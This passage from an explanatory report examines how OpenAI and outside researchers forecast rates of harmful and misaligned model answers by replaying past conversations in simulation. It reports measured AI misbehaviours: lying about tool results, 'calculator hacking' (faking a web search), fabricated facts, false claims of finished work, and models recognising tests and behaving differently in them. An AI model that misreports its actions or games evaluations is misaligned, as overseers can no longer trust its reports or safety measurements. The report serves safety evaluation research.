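| Sexual content involving minors | 7.2 | 7.9 | 12.3 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
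| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Calculator hacking means that a model uses the web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched. Lying about tools means misreporting or inventing a tool's results.

Even with 700,000 conversations, some of these rates are imprecise. A rate of 3.7 per 100,000 means about 26 answers, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.4 to 5.4 per 100,000.

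The comparison also can't reveal grader errors that affect both the forecast and the measured rate. If the grader wrongly labels many true statements as fabricated, the two can agree while both are too high. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, warns that its grader for fabricated facts has lower precision.

### Successes and failures

The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts that had previously led to bad answers. Both methods cover nine kinds of disallowed content across three releases, for 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the rate in real traffic rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of those 13, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7.

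Only four of the 13 come from the GPT-5.4 forecast, and the researchers worked out the other nine after the models' release. Three of the six mistakes with the difficult prompts were about extremism. No model had failed on any extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right about 8 and the difficult prompts about 9, so neither did much better than guessing.

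The forecasts were also roughly the right size. According to OpenAI, the median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be 15 or about 6.7. Forecast and measured rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Common failures tend to stay common from one model to the next, so a forecast can correlate highly with measured rates just by repeating an earlier model's rates. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

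The simulation did not beat that assumption of no change overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast rate p against the observed share of bad answers k with

score = −[k × log p + (1 − k) × log(1 − p)],

where lower is better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, meaning that if neither forecast were really better, the simulation would do at least this well about 66% of the time by chance.

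A few common behaviours dominate this average. The simulation's large advantage on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large disadvantage on fabricated facts. Most of the remaining shortfall came from calculator hacking, for which the forecast was 21 times too low.

The simulation's estimate was closer to the new rate than the old rate was for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for three of the other nine. The first result is less favourable than it seems, because a forecast of no change must be wrong for behaviours selected because they changed a lot. A developer also doesn't know in advance which behaviours will change that much.

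The researchers also tried to turn scores on the difficult prompts into real rates. For each kind of content, they fitted

log(real rate) = α × log(failure rate on difficult prompts) + β

to three earlier models, then applied the line to GPT-5.4. This corrects an unrepresentative test without any weights, by learning how its past scores related to real traffic. But three points are very few for fitting a line. GPT-5.4 made no mistakes on the difficult prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 violations per 100,000 answers. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation scored better on six of the nine kinds of content.

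Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search for new misbehaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 answers would have found it before release. For GPT-5.4, a search of real conversations found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no new kind of misalignment occurred in more than about 0.003% of answers, but this assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times. Calculator hacking is weak evidence for that assumption because it is a single, relatively common example.

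### Preregistration and corrections

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. Preregistration makes it harder to choose a favourable analysis after seeing the results. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real outcomes until the next day, so they made the main forecasts without knowing the outcomes, though not entirely before the release.

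After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was in the calculation that turned scores on difficult prompts into rates, and fixing it made the competing method based on those scores stronger. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look much worse than it was. The table shows the p-values at each stage, where a low value favours the simulation.

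| Version | Against no change | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The final p-value of 0.047 is below the usual threshold of 0.05, but the researchers say it shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. Without a public record of the earlier versions, readers would see only the 0.047 and could easily give it too much weight.

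Developers who test weighted estimates should choose the weights before they learn the real failure rate, because someone who already knows that rate can nearly always find weights that reproduce it.

### Why the test environment mattered more than the prompts

A forecast can fail because users send the new model different prompts, or because the test environment doesn't work like the live product. To separate the two, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer again in its own real conversations. If "replay" is the rate of bad answers in that exercise, then

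forecast/real rate = (forecast/replay) × (replay/real rate).

The ratio of forecast to replay shows the effect of using GPT-5.2's conversations instead of GPT-5.4's, since the model and the environment are the same. The ratio of replay to real rate shows the effect of the environment, since the prompts are the same.

The simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated answers differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it. Tools are a harder problem because a web search returns different results on different days. Calculator hacking depends on the browser tool, so the simulation's large error there isn't surprising.

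Weighting the prompts cannot fix errors caused by testing the model in a different setup from the one users get. If a developer runs the model without its usual system instructions or tools, they measure the wrong failure rate for every prompt, even when the generated prompts match traffic perfectly.

The small effect of the prompts is reassuring only for similar releases. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out a few months apart in the same product, and the researchers warn that the results don't show what would happen after a sudden change in what a model can do. The rates of bad answers also varied from week to week. For the median behaviour, they varied more during one model's deployment than between consecutive models, though changes to the system instructions may explain some of that. The researchers sampled from long periods and now think the most recent traffic might have worked better.

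For coding agents, a replay can't use real tools, since an untested model might delete files or leak data. The researchers had another language model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed a judging model a real and a simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. When the imitating model had no extra information, the judge chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. When it had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the judge's error rate rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give. In the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol, the error rate was 42%.

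### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method, but outsiders can't yet tell how accurate the later forecasts were. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) predicted that about 56 in 100,000 answers would violate the harassment policy. OpenAI called the method experimental and said its estimates were sometimes significantly biased. By the GPT-5.6 report in July, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with the real rates.

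In the GPT-5.6 report, GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations in simulation, and the simulated rates differed from its real rates by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. These figures measure only the quality of the simulated environment, so a forecast for a new model could be further off.

OpenAI forecast a harassment rate of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier figure for GPT-5.5. But in the same report, OpenAI predicted about as much disallowed content from the two models on average, so most of the drop probably comes from changes in how it measures violations. A developer can avoid this problem by running both models through the same simulation, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6, because an error that multiplies both rates by the same factor cancels out when they are compared. From this comparison, OpenAI predicted that violations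 involving sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers.

### WildChat as a nonprobability sample

OpenAI also ran the simulation on WildChat, a nonprobability sample of chatbot conversations that were two to three years old. It knew the real rates, so it could measure how much using this sample affected the estimates, much as statisticians did with the vaccination surveys.

The researchers drew 100,000 WildChat conversations at random and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final answer. The resulting estimates of misbehavior rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT traffic. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

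Sheahan and Carroll identified six categories of behaviour that depend on tools or long tasks, including fabricated facts and false claims to have finished the work. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. Their averages also include two older models, so they differ somewhat from the 2.44 figure. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. WildChat did reproduce GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at about the real rate, so it can reveal some tool-related failures.

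Outside researchers usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which is another handicap. When the graders for misaligned behaviour didn't see this reasoning either, the average error on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

A mismatch between synthetic data and real traffic may distort model rankings less than it distorts failure rates. Sheahan and Carroll collected answers from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 WildChat prompts and used GPT-5.4 to look for any misaligned behavior in them. For 11 of the models, they also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in entirely synthetic conversations. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, even though Petri's scenarios look nothing like ordinary traffic. This may be because both methods mostly measure general quality, which has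 improved from one generation of models to the next. A developer who only wants to know which of two models is safer may therefore need less correction than one who wants a failure rate.

### An experiment that would test reweighting

The WildChat conversations were a simple random sample, and each counted equally. The study therefore shows how far off an uncorrected nonprobability sample was, but not whether weighting would have helped.

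OpenAI could check corrected estimates against live traffic with little extra work, because it already has the graded answers and the real rates. It could weight the WildChat conversations by topic, language and number of turns to match ChatGPT's traffic totals for the relevant months. It could also derive a second set of weights from a classifier trained to distinguish WildChat prompts from a random sample of prompts in ChatGPT's traffic. Researchers would choose the features and weight-trimming rules using results from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, register them, and then apply them unchanged to a later model whose real rates they had not seen.

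The best comparison would be with that model's replay of its own conversations, because it uses the same test environment as the WildChat answers. Any difference would then come from the prompts, which are all that weighting can correct. The researchers should also report the error against the real rates, which is what developers ultimately care about.

Weighting would probably help most with sexual content, since WildChat contains far more fiction than ChatGPT's traffic and much of that fiction is sexual. It should help least with agents' failures, because WildChat has almost no such conversations. If the weighted estimates improved just as much for agents' failures, the researchers should suspect a coincidence or a mistake.

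The rarest behaviours would need more data. GPT-5.4 gives bad answers on self-harm at a real rate of 3.7 per 100,000, so a sample of 100,000 would contain about four. If uneven weights cut the effective sample size to 30,000, the estimate would be about as precise as one based on a single bad answer. Using all of WildChat's roughly one million conversations would help.

The same design could test generated prompts. The developer would run the new model on generated safety prompts, weight the prompts by rules fixed in advance, and compare the resulting estimate with the replay and with the unweighted WildChat estimate. If the weighted prompts gave a worse estimate than unweighted WildChat, which is free, there would be little reason to use them for estimating overall rates.

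### Tests that models recognise

Generated prompts can look like tests, a disadvantage that old conversations mostly avoid. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 complete conversations and asked it whether each came from a test or real use.

| Conversations | Classified as tests |
|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% |
| Deployment Simulation | 5.1% |
| Six groups of conventional tests | 98.9% to 100% |

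The conventional tests covered scheming, cheating on tasks, programming and mathematics. GPT-5.2 relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. Many of its mistakes on real traffic involved schoolwork or users informally testing the model. A short generated question about drugs might be harder to recognise than these tests, so the 99% figure may not apply to every safety dataset.

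If it did apply, weighting would be nearly useless. Suppose GPT-5.2 recognises 99% of 10,000 generated prompts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real prompts. Matching traffic on this feature would put almost 95% of the total weight on the 100 generated prompts it doesn't recognise, which would reduce the effective sample size to about 112 by Kish's formula. A developer could leave the feature out, but would then have to assume that the model behaves the same way whether or not it recognises a prompt as a test.

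That assumption is doubtful, although a model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't always do so unprompted. In the scheming tests, GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned in 26.8% of cases that its alignment was being tested. The figure was 1.2% in the cheating tests and 0.018% in real traffic.

Recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in agent safety tests and in similar real situations, such as running into a warning or a restriction during a long task. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, for better or worse depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. A weighted failure rate from recognisable tests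 could therefore be too high or too low, so the developer can't assume it is a lower limit.

Replaying real tasks makes models less likely to suspect a test, but doesn't always prevent it. OpenAI simulated GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 internal coding tasks. The model's reasoning indicated that it suspected a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the improvement, but a model can suspect a test without writing it down.

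### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. A developer would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At ChatGPT's scale, such a failure would still happen regularly, and a single case involving a weapon could matter more than thousands of rude answers.

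Williams and colleagues suggest deliberately oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it. The correction is post-stratification applied to real prompts.

Suppose a company has a billion old conversations, and its new model would fail in 100 of them. A cheap classifier picks out the riskiest 100,000, which contain 90 of the 100 failures. If the company replays 20,000 of these, it should see about 18 failures, a rate of 0.09%. The risky group makes up 0.01% of traffic, so it contributes

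0.01% × 0.09% = 0.9 failures per 10 million conversations,

with a standard error of about 24% of that figure. Without the correction, the failure would look 9,000 times as common as it is.

The other ten failures are spread over nearly a billion conversations the classifier labelled safe. If the company replayed a million of those and found no failures, the true rate among them could be as high as 30 per 10 million, which is 30 times the overall rate. So the method gives a good estimate for the dangers the classifier detects, but only a loose upper limit for the rest.

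The classifier therefore has to select conversations with a much higher failure rate than ordinary traffic. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. Selecting such conversations could help to find unexpected problems, but it would only roughly double the number of failures found, while the classifier in the example raises it 9,000-fold. A user's mood also depends on the old model's answers, and the new model may fail in different conversations.

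Some failures are rare because the model seldom gives a bad answer even to a risky prompt. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is risky, and the model fails on such prompts once in 10,000 attempts. The overall rate is again one in 10 million, but finding the risky prompts isn't enough. Sampling one answer to each of 1,000 risky prompts would give only about a 10% chance of seeing any failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes a method designed for this case, which weights replies instead of prompts.

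In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a test. They estimated the probability that each prompt would produce a harmful answer and found that the highest probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts. This let them forecast the worst cases among up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The method works only if later prompts come from the same distribution as the tested ones, so a mismatch between generated prompts and traffic would carry over into the forecast.

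Wu and Hilton, in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared two ways of estimating these probabilities on small models. One searches for inputs that trigger a rare output and then corrects the estimate for the search. The other extrapolates from the model's internal calculations on ordinary inputs. The search method was more accurate, and both beat random sampling. But the correction requires a formula for how likely each input is, and nobody has one for real users' messages. A developer would have to estimate that likelihood and would face the same difficulties as in estimating any other density ratio.

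All these methods can also miss dangers that come with new abilities. If a new model can control a web browser and the old one couldn't, conversations with the old one may contain no request that would trigger the worst failures. Williams and colleagues therefore recommend continuing to invest in other tests aimed at rare, severe failures.
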